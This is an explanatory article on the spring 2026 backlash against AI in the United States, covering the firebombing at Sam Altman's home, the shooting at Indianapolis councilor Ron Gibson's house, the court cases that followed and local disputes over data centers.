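# The anti-AI backlash and violence of spring 2026

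## What happened in the spring of 2026?

In April and May 2026, American news organizations began to describe a popular revolt against artificial intelligence (AI). They applied this description to a shooting at a city councilor's home in Indianapolis, a firebombing at a technology executive's home in San Francisco, local disputes over AI data centers, graduates booing commencement speakers, and polls in which Americans expressed distrust of the technology. The main events took place within about six weeks. The participants who have been identified had different motives.

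The executive is Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. He is probably the best-known person in the AI industry and has spoken publicly about the technology's dangers as well as its promise. The councilor is Ron Gibson, a Democrat who has sat on the Indianapolis City-County Council since 2023 and had backed a plan for a data center in his district.

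Five dates recur in the coverage:

- April 6, Indianapolis. Shortly before 1 a.m. someone fired 13 rounds at Gibson's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Gibson's statement in WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026).
- April 10, San Francisco. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail (a crude firebomb) at Altman's home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).
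- April 12, San Francisco. A passenger in a car appeared to fire a shot outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people, who left custody without formal charges, according to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman's Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026).
- May 8, Orlando. Graduates at the University of Central Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, for calling AI the "next industrial revolution". 404 Media described the scene in *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*.
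- May 15, Tucson. Graduates at the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, over his remarks on AI, according to NTD's *Former Google CEO Gets Booed at Graduation Ceremony Over Remarks About AI* (2026).

The strength of the evidence for an anti-AI motive differs a good deal among the three April incidents. An anti-AI motive here means that someone acted out of opposition to AI, AI companies or data centers; a target's connection with AI does not establish one. In Indianapolis, the evidence is the note. The city's police had shared nothing about a suspect or a motive by mid-April, according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a Washington Post article that ran under that title in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

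Prosecutors have much more evidence in the firebombing case, including an anti-AI document they say Moreno-Gama was carrying. The Associated Press reported in *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) that he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer attributes the episode to acute psychosis.

No public evidence points to an anti-AI motive for the shot fired on April 12. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly), and an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. Metro Weekly still counted it as the second time in a few days that someone had targeted the house. On the evidence so far, the shot does not belong in a count of attacks on Altman, although a count based on headlines would include it.

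### Data centers and who approves them

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. It uses a lot of electricity and often water for cooling. AI companies need data centers both to train models and to answer users' questions. Training a model means processing enormous amounts of text, images or other data on thousands of specialized chips, often for months. Each answer takes a little more computing, so demand grows with the number of users even if companies train no new models.

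ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, according to a New York Times article that the Miami Herald also ran as *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. The AI industry has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Computing power is now the AI labs' "most valuable resource", according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026).

This gives local governments leverage they do not have over most technologies. A rural county that can do little about ChatGPT can still refuse to allow a data center.

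The United States has no federal license specifically for data centers. Towns and counties control land use through zoning, which sets the permitted uses for each piece of land. A developer who wants to build on farmland or near houses often needs a rezoning, which changes those uses. Procedures vary, but commonly the developer applies, planning staff review the application, a planning commission holds a public hearing and votes, and an elected council or county board makes the final decision. If the zoning already permits a data center, the project may need little more than building permits, and the neighbors may get no hearing. Opponents who want a delay rather than a refusal ask for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on approving or building a type of project.

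More than one body can hold these powers, as in Indianapolis. On April 1, five days before the shooting, the city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved the project that a company called Metrobloks had proposed in Gibson's district, according to WRTV's *'No Data Centers'* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, in the report that JL (2026) reposted in *How Americans' Anti-AI Rebellion Is Becoming "Acute Crisis" Threatening Growth*, described Gibson as having himself "recently approved" a data center, but in the local account he supported a project that the commission approved. In July the commission rejected calls for a moratorium, and the council's president, Maggie Lewis, prepared to introduce one anyway, as Hedrick (2026) reported in *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt*.

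Projects can also run into trouble outside zoning. A utility may need a state regulator to approve its contract to supply the electricity, as with a data center that the software company Oracle plans near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Thousands of people around the country have filed objections in such proceedings, according to the Journal. A company that generates its own power on site may need an air permit. Opponents can also sue, or try to replace the officials who voted for the project. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, did both after learning that a data center was planned 300 yards from their home.

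### What people object to

The Snyders object to the data center's local effects. Bart Snyder heard that it would use more than 4 million gallons of water a day, and he worried about the aquifer and the pond where he fishes for bass. Residents elsewhere cite noise and rising power bills. People can object on these grounds without having a view of AI in general; the Snyders told the Times that they had not known what a data center was until they found out one was coming.

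Other people fear for their jobs. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it was cutting 10% of its workforce, and several companies attributed steep job cuts to AI. Census Bureau data show about 150,000 fewer tech jobs in 2025 than in 2022, although that figure alone does not show how many of those jobs AI replaced. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that AI will create more jobs. Musicians, writers and illustrators are also afraid, because companies trained AI models on copyrighted work and the models now produce songs, pictures and books that compete with it.

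Parents worry that AI will undermine schooling and harm children's mental health. Much of this worry stems from lingering anger about social media. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for an addictive product that harmed a young user, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from sexual predators. Neither case involved AI, but both shaped what people expect of these companies. Amy Kremer, a former leader in the conservative Tea Party movement who now chairs the anti-AI group Humans First, cited the "monster of social media" as one of her reasons for getting involved.

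Concentrated wealth comes up alongside nearly all of these. The critics whom the Times interviewed felt that Silicon Valley's richest people would get the profits while everyone else would bear the burdens. The columnist David Wallace-Wells put it more sharply in the same newspaper on May 8, writing that to many Americans the biggest AI labs look like "the new faces of American oligarchy", in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026). This concern is probably what holds the opposition together, if anything does, though a reporter's interviews and a columnist's reading are thin evidence for what millions of people think.

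The fifth complaint is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Those who take this risk seriously argue that developers may build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what people want. Some industry leaders have voiced related fears. Altman told lawmakers in 2023 that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". However, the Post reported that Americans' pessimism about AI generally came from more immediate concerns, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships.

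Two protest groups belong mainly to this last strand. PauseAI wants governments to agree to halt development of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show they are safe. It works through petitions, lobbying and lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, a smaller group, wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and it describes its civil disobedience as nonviolent.

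These complaints call for different remedies. Moving a data center to the next county would satisfy the Snyders but not someone who expects extinction, and a treaty against superintelligence could leave the data center where it is. The same difference separates the two attacks that newspapers most often paired. The note at Gibson's door concerned data centers, while the document in the Altman case warned of "our impending extinction", according to the federal criminal complaint (prosecutors' written accusations, filed before any trial). Even if the prosecutors' account of the Altman case and Gibson's account of the other attack are both accurate, the two share no cause beyond hostility to something connected with AI.

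Still, a complaint about livelihoods or social media can lead a person into an organization whose founders worried about extinction. Jack Gardner, a rock bassist in Boise, Idaho, objected to AI systems that made songs out of copyrighted music. He and his wife Cathryn, who teaches elementary school band, then started a local branch of PauseAI. The branch has ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition to slow AI, and the Times found that its support came from Boise's artists. Humans First, Kremer's group, grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks.

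### How the events became one story

The press began linking the Indianapolis shooting to a wider backlash against AI before anyone attacked Altman's home. On April 7, the day after the shooting, Angelo (2026) wrote at the start of a Fortune article, *A councilmember backed a data center project*, that a nationwide backlash to AI infrastructure had "just turned violent in Indianapolis". The claim rested on one shooting with no known suspect. A week later, the Post covered the shooting together with the firebombing. It also cited the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, which had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. The Post's reporters noted that the Indianapolis police had given no motive.

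The New York Times article followed at the end of April, and IFP (2026), a digest hosted by New York University, carried an extract on April 30. The article focused on ordinary people who had never been political: the Snyders, the Gardners and an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas. The Times called them part of "a growing national movement" and described a coalition from the right-wing populist Steve Bannon to the progressive senator Bernie Sanders. The article said little about violence. It gave the firebombing one sentence, which said the attack had made the risks clear to tech leaders, and did not mention Gibson.

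On May 17 Axios reported an AI "hate wave," citing the boos Caulfield received in Orlando, bad polls and a record number of canceled data centers. It made the case for a backlash without mentioning the violence.

Two days later, the Wall Street Journal brought these events together in a report that circulated under the headline Political Wire used on May 19. *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026) covered the booing of Schmidt, the polls, the Molotov cocktail, the 13 shots and the blocked data centers. Its central claim was that a "wave of anger" had brought protests, swayed elections and "spurred isolated acts of violence". "Isolated" fairly describes what investigators had found, but "spurred" is a claim about cause that would require evidence of a motive in each case, and in Indianapolis nobody had established who fired the gun.

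Later retellings were less cautious. Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026), a short summary of the Journal's report, listed "Molotov cocktails thrown at CEO homes and bullets fired at city councilmen's doors" among the ways Americans were voicing displeasure. In fact, one firebomb had been thrown at one executive's home, and shots had been fired at one councilman's door. The summary also put Senator Josh Hawley's remark that people feel "under siege" right after that list, whereas in the Journal it had followed figures on towns trying to ban data centers. Its headline said that the rebellion had cost the industry $156 billion, but that was the value of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in 2025, some of which may still be built.

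The reporters still had evidence of a backlash. People in many states were fighting data centers, the boos are on video, and the critics in the Times article were finding allies they would not have looked for a year earlier. Bart Snyder, a self-described hard-core Republican, said of people in other parties, "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces." Such alliances could be the start of a movement, at least against data centers.

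The press accounts make two claims that need separate evidence. The Times described people with different grievances who increasingly work together, which can be tested by looking at who organizes with whom and what they ask for. The Journal described a national mood that produces votes, boos and gunfire alike. That claim depends on the motives of particular people, at least one of whom nobody has publicly identified. Only a case-by-case review can show whether the spring of 2026 saw one movement, or several disputes and a few crimes that newspapers reported together.

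## Who attacked Sam Altman's home, and why?

Prosecutors have accused one person of the firebombing, Daniel Moreno-Gama of Spring, Texas, a suburb of Houston. At the time he was 20, attended community college, worked part-time at a pizzeria and had no criminal history. The public evidence includes surveillance video from both scenes and a document he apparently wrote to explain himself. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, but his lawyers have publicly talked less about who threw the firebomb than about his state of mind and whether prosecutors have overcharged him.

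### What happened on April 10

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the fullest account of that night, in an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the federal charges. At about 3:37 a.m., according to the statement, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he fled. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and the document. By the agent's times, the two incidents were more than 80 minutes apart, although some news reports said less than an hour.

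No one was hurt, and Villalobos described no fire damage beyond the gate. By early May, officials still had not said whether Altman was at home during the attack (Newsday, 2026).

Villalobos included only the facts needed to show probable cause, the reasonable basis for suspicion that a judge requires before issuing an arrest warrant. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) described police records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. According to the records, Moreno-Gama was at a San Francisco hotel from April 6, spent the night of April 8 in Redding, more than 200 miles to the north, and returned to the same hotel the next day. Authorities have not explained the trip. Two days after the firebombing, a housekeeper found a firearm in a room registered to him.

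The records also show that a young woman phoned the hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout for Moreno-Gama, which raised the possibility of an accomplice. Police were trying to identify her. She may have known about a plan or just been doing him a favor. The call is weak evidence either way, and the federal complaint names no one else.

### The document and the online posts

The document had three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", carried Moreno-Gama's name. According to Villalobos, he wrote in it that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and he listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said that in this part he advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and their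 investors, and asked others to join his movement.

The second part was about the danger AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman, to be read "if you make it", in which the writer urged him to treat his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama also appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas.

He appears to have written at least some of this before he knew how the attack would turn out, since "killed /attempted to kill" covers both outcomes and the letter makes sense only if Altman lives. Prosecutors can use the wording to argue that he expected the attack to be lethal. The affidavit reproduces only a few lines of the document, which show that he feared extinction and blamed particular people for it, but not what he thought killing them would achieve.

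He had been posting on Substack, a newsletter platform, since January, and investigators found that his posts expressed a fear that AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026). He had also joined the protest group PauseAI's public forum on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI told the press that he joined about two years before the attack and posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

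That is a little more than one message a month. The count comes from PauseAI, which had good reason to play down the connection, but so few messages fit someone on the edge of the group better than an organizer. PauseAI said he had no role in the organization. The Next Web reported that a moderator had warned him that advocating violence could get him removed. The group banned him from the forum after the attack, and Discord banned him from the whole platform. None of this is evidence that anyone in PauseAI knew what he was planning.

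### The charges

The San Francisco district attorney and the federal government are each prosecuting Moreno-Gama. The state case has eight charges, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home appears in federal court*.

| Court | Charges | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| California state court | Two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson, attempted arson of an occupied building, possession of an incendiary device, possession of a flammable or combustible substance, attempted criminal threats, among others | 19 years to life |
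| Federal court | Attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives | 5 to 20 years |
| Federal court | Possession of an unregistered firearm | Up to 10 years |

The firearm charge, as filed, appears to concern the firebombs rather than the gun in the hotel room. Federal law counts a "destructive device" as a firearm, and that term includes incendiary devices. Villalobos quoted that definition and did not mention the gun.

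Federal prosecutors allege that Moreno-Gama came to San Francisco to kill Altman, but neither federal charge requires them to prove that he meant to kill anyone. Intent to kill is central to the state case. The federal explosives statute covers malicious attempts to damage property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it, which is presumably why Villalobos noted that OpenAI does business across state lines.

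Neither case includes a terrorism charge. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials. The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reported this without the condition, which made the decision sound settled.

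Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a general crime, so the label mostly affects how agents investigate and how long a sentence prosecutors seek. To fit the definition, a crime must appear intended to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to influence the government by such means. In the parts of the document that prosecutors have made public, the writer addressed Altman, other people in the industry and possible followers, and made no demand of any government. A list of names under the title "Your Last Warning" could well count as intimidating civilians, but it does not obviously meet the test that Missakian set out, at least based on what he has released.

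### Conviction and illness

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said Moreno-Gama tried to kill Altman because of Altman's work on AI, and she pointed to the writings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Cites Mental Crisis in Altman Case* (2026). Around the time of Moreno-Gama's first federal appearance, she also said there was no evidence that he had mental health problems, and she described him as "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be".

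Diamond Ward, his public defender in state court, had already given a different account. After his first appearance on April 14, she said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She also said that he has autism (Fox News). By July she was describing the crisis as acute psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations.

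Ward's "property crime" argument rests on the result, which was a small fire on a gate and no injuries. But attempted murder does not require an injury. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended to kill and took a direct step toward doing it. The result still has some bearing on intent. A person who throws a single firebomb that lands on an outer gate, then leaves, may have wanted to kill the people inside, or to frighten them, or may have had no workable plan.

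The document is the best evidence against the milder readings, since in it he apparently described the act as a killing or an attempted one. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* covers the May 12 bail hearing, where Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan said he had planned for weeks to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive from Texas, find Altman and buy kerosene. She said he wanted to kill the people in the house, or "flush them out" and kill them as they left.

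The second half of that theory is harder to reconcile with the known facts. According to Villalobos, he fled after throwing the device. The list of items police took from him at OpenAI's headquarters includes no gun, and the housekeeper found one at the hotel two days later. If that was the gun he brought from Texas, he probably left it at the hotel when he went to Altman's home. Prosecutors may have an answer they have not made public.

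The attempted murder count involving Altman is also stronger than the one involving a security guard at the house. The document names Altman, but the parts prosecutors have released don't mention a guard. The defendant's alleged threat to kill anyone inside came later, at the headquarters. To convict him on the count involving the guard, prosecutors will need to show that he meant to kill whoever was at the house, or that he knew the guard was there and meant to kill him.

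The evidence of mental illness has grown since April, though much of it comes through his lawyers. His parents said soon after the attack that he had recently begun to have mental health problems. Ward told the court in May that the defendant had sought treatment for psychosis, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. Trevisan objected that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward replied that the defense did not have to give prosecutors anything more until 30 days before trial. On July 8 the court heard that the defendant had a diagnosis serious enough to qualify him for a treatment program, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

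Jenkins's statement that there was no evidence of illness therefore looks out of date. But a diagnosis does not establish that the defendant was psychotic on the night of April 10, or that psychosis kept him from forming an intent to kill. His autism probably matters less than the defense first implied. Autism is a lifelong condition, so it does not by itself explain why he would attack someone in April 2026.

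A person can be mentally ill and also hold a belief that motivates him, though lawyers on both sides have an interest in presenting belief and illness as alternatives. What he wanted is a separate question from how well he could judge reality or control himself. Psychotic people often build delusions out of ideas already around them, and plenty of people who are not ill believe that AI could cause extinction. Weeks of preparation do not rule out psychosis either, because someone with a delusion can still rent a car and check into a hotel.

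The order of events suggests that his belief in the danger of AI came before the crisis. He joined PauseAI's forum about two years before the attack, while the treatment Ward described began only two months before it. Symptoms can start well before treatment, so this is far from certain. Ward said on May 5 that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. On her account, the conviction was real and the crisis turned it violent. Jenkins would say that the conviction was enough without the crisis. The line about a sign from the divine could support either view, since it could be grandiose thinking or an ordinary turn of phrase from a young man whose church was supporting him.

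Judge Kenneth Wine could rule on bail without choosing between these accounts. Ward asked him to release Moreno-Gama outright or set bail at $10,000, citing her client's family support and saying his mother had moved to be near him. Nuha Abusamra, another of Moreno-Gama's public defenders, asked whether the case would look the same if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. Trevisan called the suggestion of favoritism "offensive and untrue". Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, but said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". He found clear and convincing evidence that Moreno-Gama was a danger to the public and kept him in jail.

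The evidence for an anti-AI motive is strong under either side's account. If the defendant was psychotic, as the defense says, he was less responsible for the attack, but he would still have chosen his target because of his beliefs about AI.

### Where the case stands

The state case has moved slowly, partly at the defense's request. Wine postponed the arraignment, where a defendant answers the charges, from April 14 to May 5. That day Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty, and a judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. The court had scheduled a preliminary hearing for May 15, but a judge moved it to August 19 after the defense asked for more time. At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence to go to trial, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

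In June, Maxwell reported that the defense was seeking mental health diversion. Under this California procedure, a judge can suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and can dismiss the charges if he completes it. The defendant must have a qualifying diagnosis, and the judge must also be satisfied that he will not pose an unreasonable risk to public safety during treatment. Wine's finding in May would have made that hard to argue. On July 8, Ward told reporters that the defense was not pursuing diversion "at this time". She said her client was now receiving treatment, and the hearing or a later stage of the case would expose what she called the district attorney's false narrative.

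It is unclear whether the August 19 hearing took place, and news organizations have not reported an outcome. If it went ahead, the judge could have sent all the charges to trial, reduced some or dismissed some. The attempted murder counts were the most likely to be contested.

The status of the federal case is even less clear. Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court on May 1, before Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson. Prosecutors asked the judge to hold him as a danger and a flight risk. His federal defender, Jodi Linker, did not seek his release, since he was already in jail on the state charges, but she reserved the right to ask later. Hixson set a preliminary hearing for May 12. The hearing would have been unnecessary if a grand jury had indicted Moreno-Gama first, but it is not clear whether one has. The federal charges were still pending in June. No reported ruling or plea in either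 court has established his guilt.

### The gunfire on April 12

Early on Sunday, April 12, two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police went to Altman's neighborhood to investigate possible gunfire. Investigators learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence around that time. They traced the car, searched a home and seized three firearms, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026). Police arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge. The police did not mention Altman, OpenAI or AI in their announcement.

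The connection to Altman comes from the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, which reported that a Honda sedan stopped in front of his property and the passenger appeared to fire a round. The Next Web repeated the report. If it is accurate, the suspicion was reasonable at first, because someone had attacked the same house two days earlier and a car that stops outside is less likely to be there by chance than one that drives past.

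But the offense police chose suggests that the pair were not targeting Altman's home. Police booked them for negligent discharge, which does not require a target, rather than for shooting at an inhabited house, a separate and more serious crime. A booking is only a first step, so police might have been keeping their options open while they investigated. But OpenAI had good reason to take a second attack seriously, and it issued its denial to Fox News the next day.

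The two left custody without formal charges, although several outlets wrote that they had been "charged". Police book a suspect on the offense they think fits, and prosecutors then decide whether to file charges in court. It is unclear whether prosecutors later filed any against the two.

Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* is more cautious in its text than in its headline, saying that the house "may have been the target of a second attack". The Next Web reported OpenAI's denial and said the link between the two incidents was unresolved, but it also referred to "the attacks". To call the gunfire a second attack on Altman, a reporter would need evidence that whoever fired was aiming at his home or trying to frighten him. The public evidence about the gunfire consists of its location and date, whereas the firebombing case has a document,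 two years of online activity and an alleged threat at OpenAI's door.

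## Who shot at Ron Gibson's home, and what have other local officials faced?

Nobody has publicly identified the person who shot at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. Police had arrested no one by May 4, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026), and no news organization had reported an arrest by early December. Without a known suspect, there are no online posts to examine. The public evidence of motive is a three-word note and the timing of the attack, five days after a contentious vote on a data center.

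### The night of April 6

Gibson said the shooting happened between 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. on the Monday after Easter. He and his eight-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt. In a statement quoted by the nonprofit newsroom Mirror Indy (2026), Gibson said the bullets struck a few steps from the dining room table where his son had been playing with Legos the day before.

Police did not arrive until about 9 a.m. According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*, Gibson told reporters that evening that breaking glass had woken him and his son, but that he hadn't realized until morning that gunfire had broken his storm door. His written statement said that gunfire woke them, which is consistent with this account if he understood only later what he had heard.

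The note was handwritten and sealed in a zip-closed plastic bag. Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", which suggests that they thought someone had chosen Gibson's home and that they saw no sign of a wider series of attacks. They did not give a motive. A city police task force on violent crime took the case with help from the FBI, which told ABC News that the city was in charge (Good Morning America, 2026).

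The council met that evening with extra security. Gibson said the attack would not deter him and repeated his support for the data center, which he said would move his district "from blight to opportunity". Mayor Joe Hogsett promised to use all available resources to find whoever was responsible.

The project's opponents condemned the shooting the same day. Protect Martindale-Brightwood, a neighborhood group formed to fight the data center, said any message at the scene had no connection with the group, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The group also said it would not let violence "define this movement". It had an obvious interest in distancing itself from the gunman, but nothing police have made public contradicts its denial.

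### What the note can and cannot prove

An opponent of data centers probably fired the shots and left the note to explain them. The commission had voted only days earlier, Gibson was the project's most visible supporter on the council, and the plastic bag suggests that someone prepared the note in advance and wanted to protect it until he found it.

That is still an inference, because the note does not establish who wrote it or that the writer also fired the gun. Police arrived about eight hours after the shooting, and no public account mentions a witness who saw anyone at the door. Someone with a private grudge against Gibson could have used a well-known controversy as cover, or someone could have written the note to discredit the project's opponents. There is no evidence for either possibility, but investigators would have to rule out both. Fingerprints, DNA or handwriting would help only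 if investigators had a suspect to compare them with.

The note also doesn't indicate whether the shooter meant to kill Gibson or to scare him. Firing thirteen rounds at the front door of an occupied house could easily have killed someone either way. Indiana prosecutors could bring a felony charge for recklessly shooting into an inhabited home without proving either intention or any motive.

Even if the note was sincere, the shooter's view of AI would still be unknown, since local complaints in Indianapolis were mostly about pollution, utility bills and tax breaks. PBS reported that Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, said data centers had become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and pro-environment views. Any of these views could lie behind the note's three words. Abrams was describing a general pattern, and the details of the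 Indianapolis case were still unclear when she spoke.

### The dispute in Martindale-Brightwood

Martindale-Brightwood is a historically Black neighborhood that grew up around railroads and lead smelting. Those industries left contaminated soil when they closed, and residents have spent years trying to get it cleaned up. Metrobloks, a Los Angeles developer, wants to build on nearly 14 acres there, on the site of a drive-in theater that closed in the 1980s. Its plan includes two large buildings, backup generators and cooling systems. The site is near homes, a public library and one of the area's few grocery stores.

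Mirror Indy and Axios put the cost at $500 million. In July, Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy development staff recommend $56M in tax breaks for Martindale-Brightwood data center* (2026) reported that Metrobloks planned to spend $250 million. The lower figure may leave out equipment that a tenant would buy, though none of the reports explains the gap.

Residents feared noise, pollution and higher utility costs, and they objected to giving tax breaks to a business that would create few permanent jobs. Some carried signs that read "Data centers are the new redlining", a reference to the practice of denying mortgages and investment to Black neighborhoods. Indianapolis has no zoning category for data centers, and Josh Riddick, an organizer with the Black Church Coalition, argued that if the city allowed one beside a grocery store, a library and houses, a data center could "go anywhere".

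Gibson responded that this project differed from the much larger ones proposed elsewhere in the region. He told the commission that construction would support about 300 jobs over three years. The project was also expected to bring in about $10 million a year in property tax, and Metrobloks pledged $2.5 million for affordable housing and infrastructure in the neighborhood. Its chief executive, Ernest Popescu, said the pledge could grow to $20 million, depending on the size of the company's tax break. Cierra Johnson, who leads the neighborhood group One Voice Martindale Brightwood, called the original sum "pennies in exchange for our health and well being".

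Metrobloks has a fairly good case on water. It plans a closed-loop system, which recirculates the same water instead of evaporating it. The company says filling the system would take about 19,000 gallons for the first building and about 47,500 for the second. Together, that is less than 2% of what Bart Snyder had heard the data center near his Indiana farm would use in a day.

Its assurance about electricity is weaker. Metrobloks said it would buy power through contracts with AES Indiana, the local utility, "rather than pulling from the residential grid". But AES Indiana also supplies the city's homes, and a contract with the utility does not by itself create a separate supply. The company's lawyer, Tyler Ochs, said Metrobloks would pay all the project's utility costs, according to WFYI. Whether that would protect other customers depends on which costs the utility and its regulators attribute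 to the project.

### Did Gibson vote for the data center?

Gibson had not voted on the data center when the shooting happened. The Washington Examiner reported in the headline of *Indianapolis city councilman says house was shot at* (2026) that the attack came after he voted for the project, but the Metropolitan Development Commission held the April 1 vote, and Gibson is not a member.

The mayor and the council fill the commission's nine seats by appointment. Metrobloks filed its rezoning petition in October 2025, days after residents stopped traffic in protest. A hearing examiner, an official who reviews such applications for the commission, recommended approval in February. On April 1 the commission held a hearing of about two hours and approved the project 6-2. The members asked questions but did not explain their votes.

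Gibson spoke in favor of the project at that hearing, and the crowd booed him. When someone asked opponents to stand, most of the room stood. Mirror Indy photographed Gibson smiling after the vote while audience members shouted at him.

The Examiner's mistake matters less than it might seem, because Gibson had real power over whether the project went ahead. Commission approvals go to the City-County Council, which usually passes them in a batch. A councilor can instead "call down" a project, which forces a public hearing and a separate vote, and the full council can override the commission. Gibson, who represents the district, was the obvious person to do this, but he had announced before the shooting that he would not. Axios wrote that his decision nearly guaranteed the project would pass. "This project met those standards," he told Mirror Indy, referring to the commission's land-use rules.

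So opponents had a reason to blame Gibson in particular, and a lawful request to make of him. On May 4, four weeks after the shooting, another councilor, Jesse Brown, moved to take the project off the agenda, which would have required the council to hold the public hearing that opponents wanted before a final vote. His motion failed, and the council approved the rezoning. WFYI's report describes Gibson as a supporter but does not give his vote that night. At the same meeting, the council passed a nonbinding resolution from Brown that urged the commission to pause approvals of high-impact data centers.

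### What became of the project

Several residents and the Hoosier Environmental Council had already asked a judge on May 1 to overturn the commission's decision, Mirror Indy reported. They argue that the commission misapplied the standards for variances, which are exceptions to zoning rules. Metrobloks needed variances because its building would be nearly twice as tall as the city recommends for the area, closer to the road and short of parking. They also say the company did not adequately study the effects on the environment, water, utilities and traffic.

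The residents want the court to void the approval and block construction, according to WFYI's *Martindale-Brightwood residents take data center fight to court, citing environmental racism* (2026). They say building on a site with a history of industrial pollution could contaminate groundwater, and that the project would continue a "legacy of environmental racism". Residents of Decatur Township, on the southwest side of the county, have filed a similar challenge to a much bigger data center planned by Sabey, a Seattle developer.

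Johnson told Mirror Indy that residents felt "sidelined" and suspected that the outcome "may have been predetermined". Hogsett's office said it did not get involved in zoning decisions, but Indianapolis Economic Development Inc., a nonprofit that his administration set up, had written to the commissioners asking them to approve the project. The letter gives her suspicion some support, but it does not show that the commissioners had made up their minds before the hearing.

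She also stated a fallback position that was much more negotiable than the note's demand. Ideally, nothing would be built and the neighborhood would develop the site according to its own plan, but failing that, she wanted "real investment in the neighborhood that is enforceable".

By summer the debate had turned to money. City development staff recommended $56 million in tax breaks in July. *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium* (Anderson, 2026) linked Council President Maggie Lewis's July plan for a moratorium to months of protests at city meetings. In October Metrobloks offered $22.5 million for the neighborhood if the tax breaks were approved. *Residents leave data center meeting with more questions than answers* (Benson, 2026) found that many residents still did not want the project on any terms. Johnson, who lives near the site, said she had considered moving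 away.

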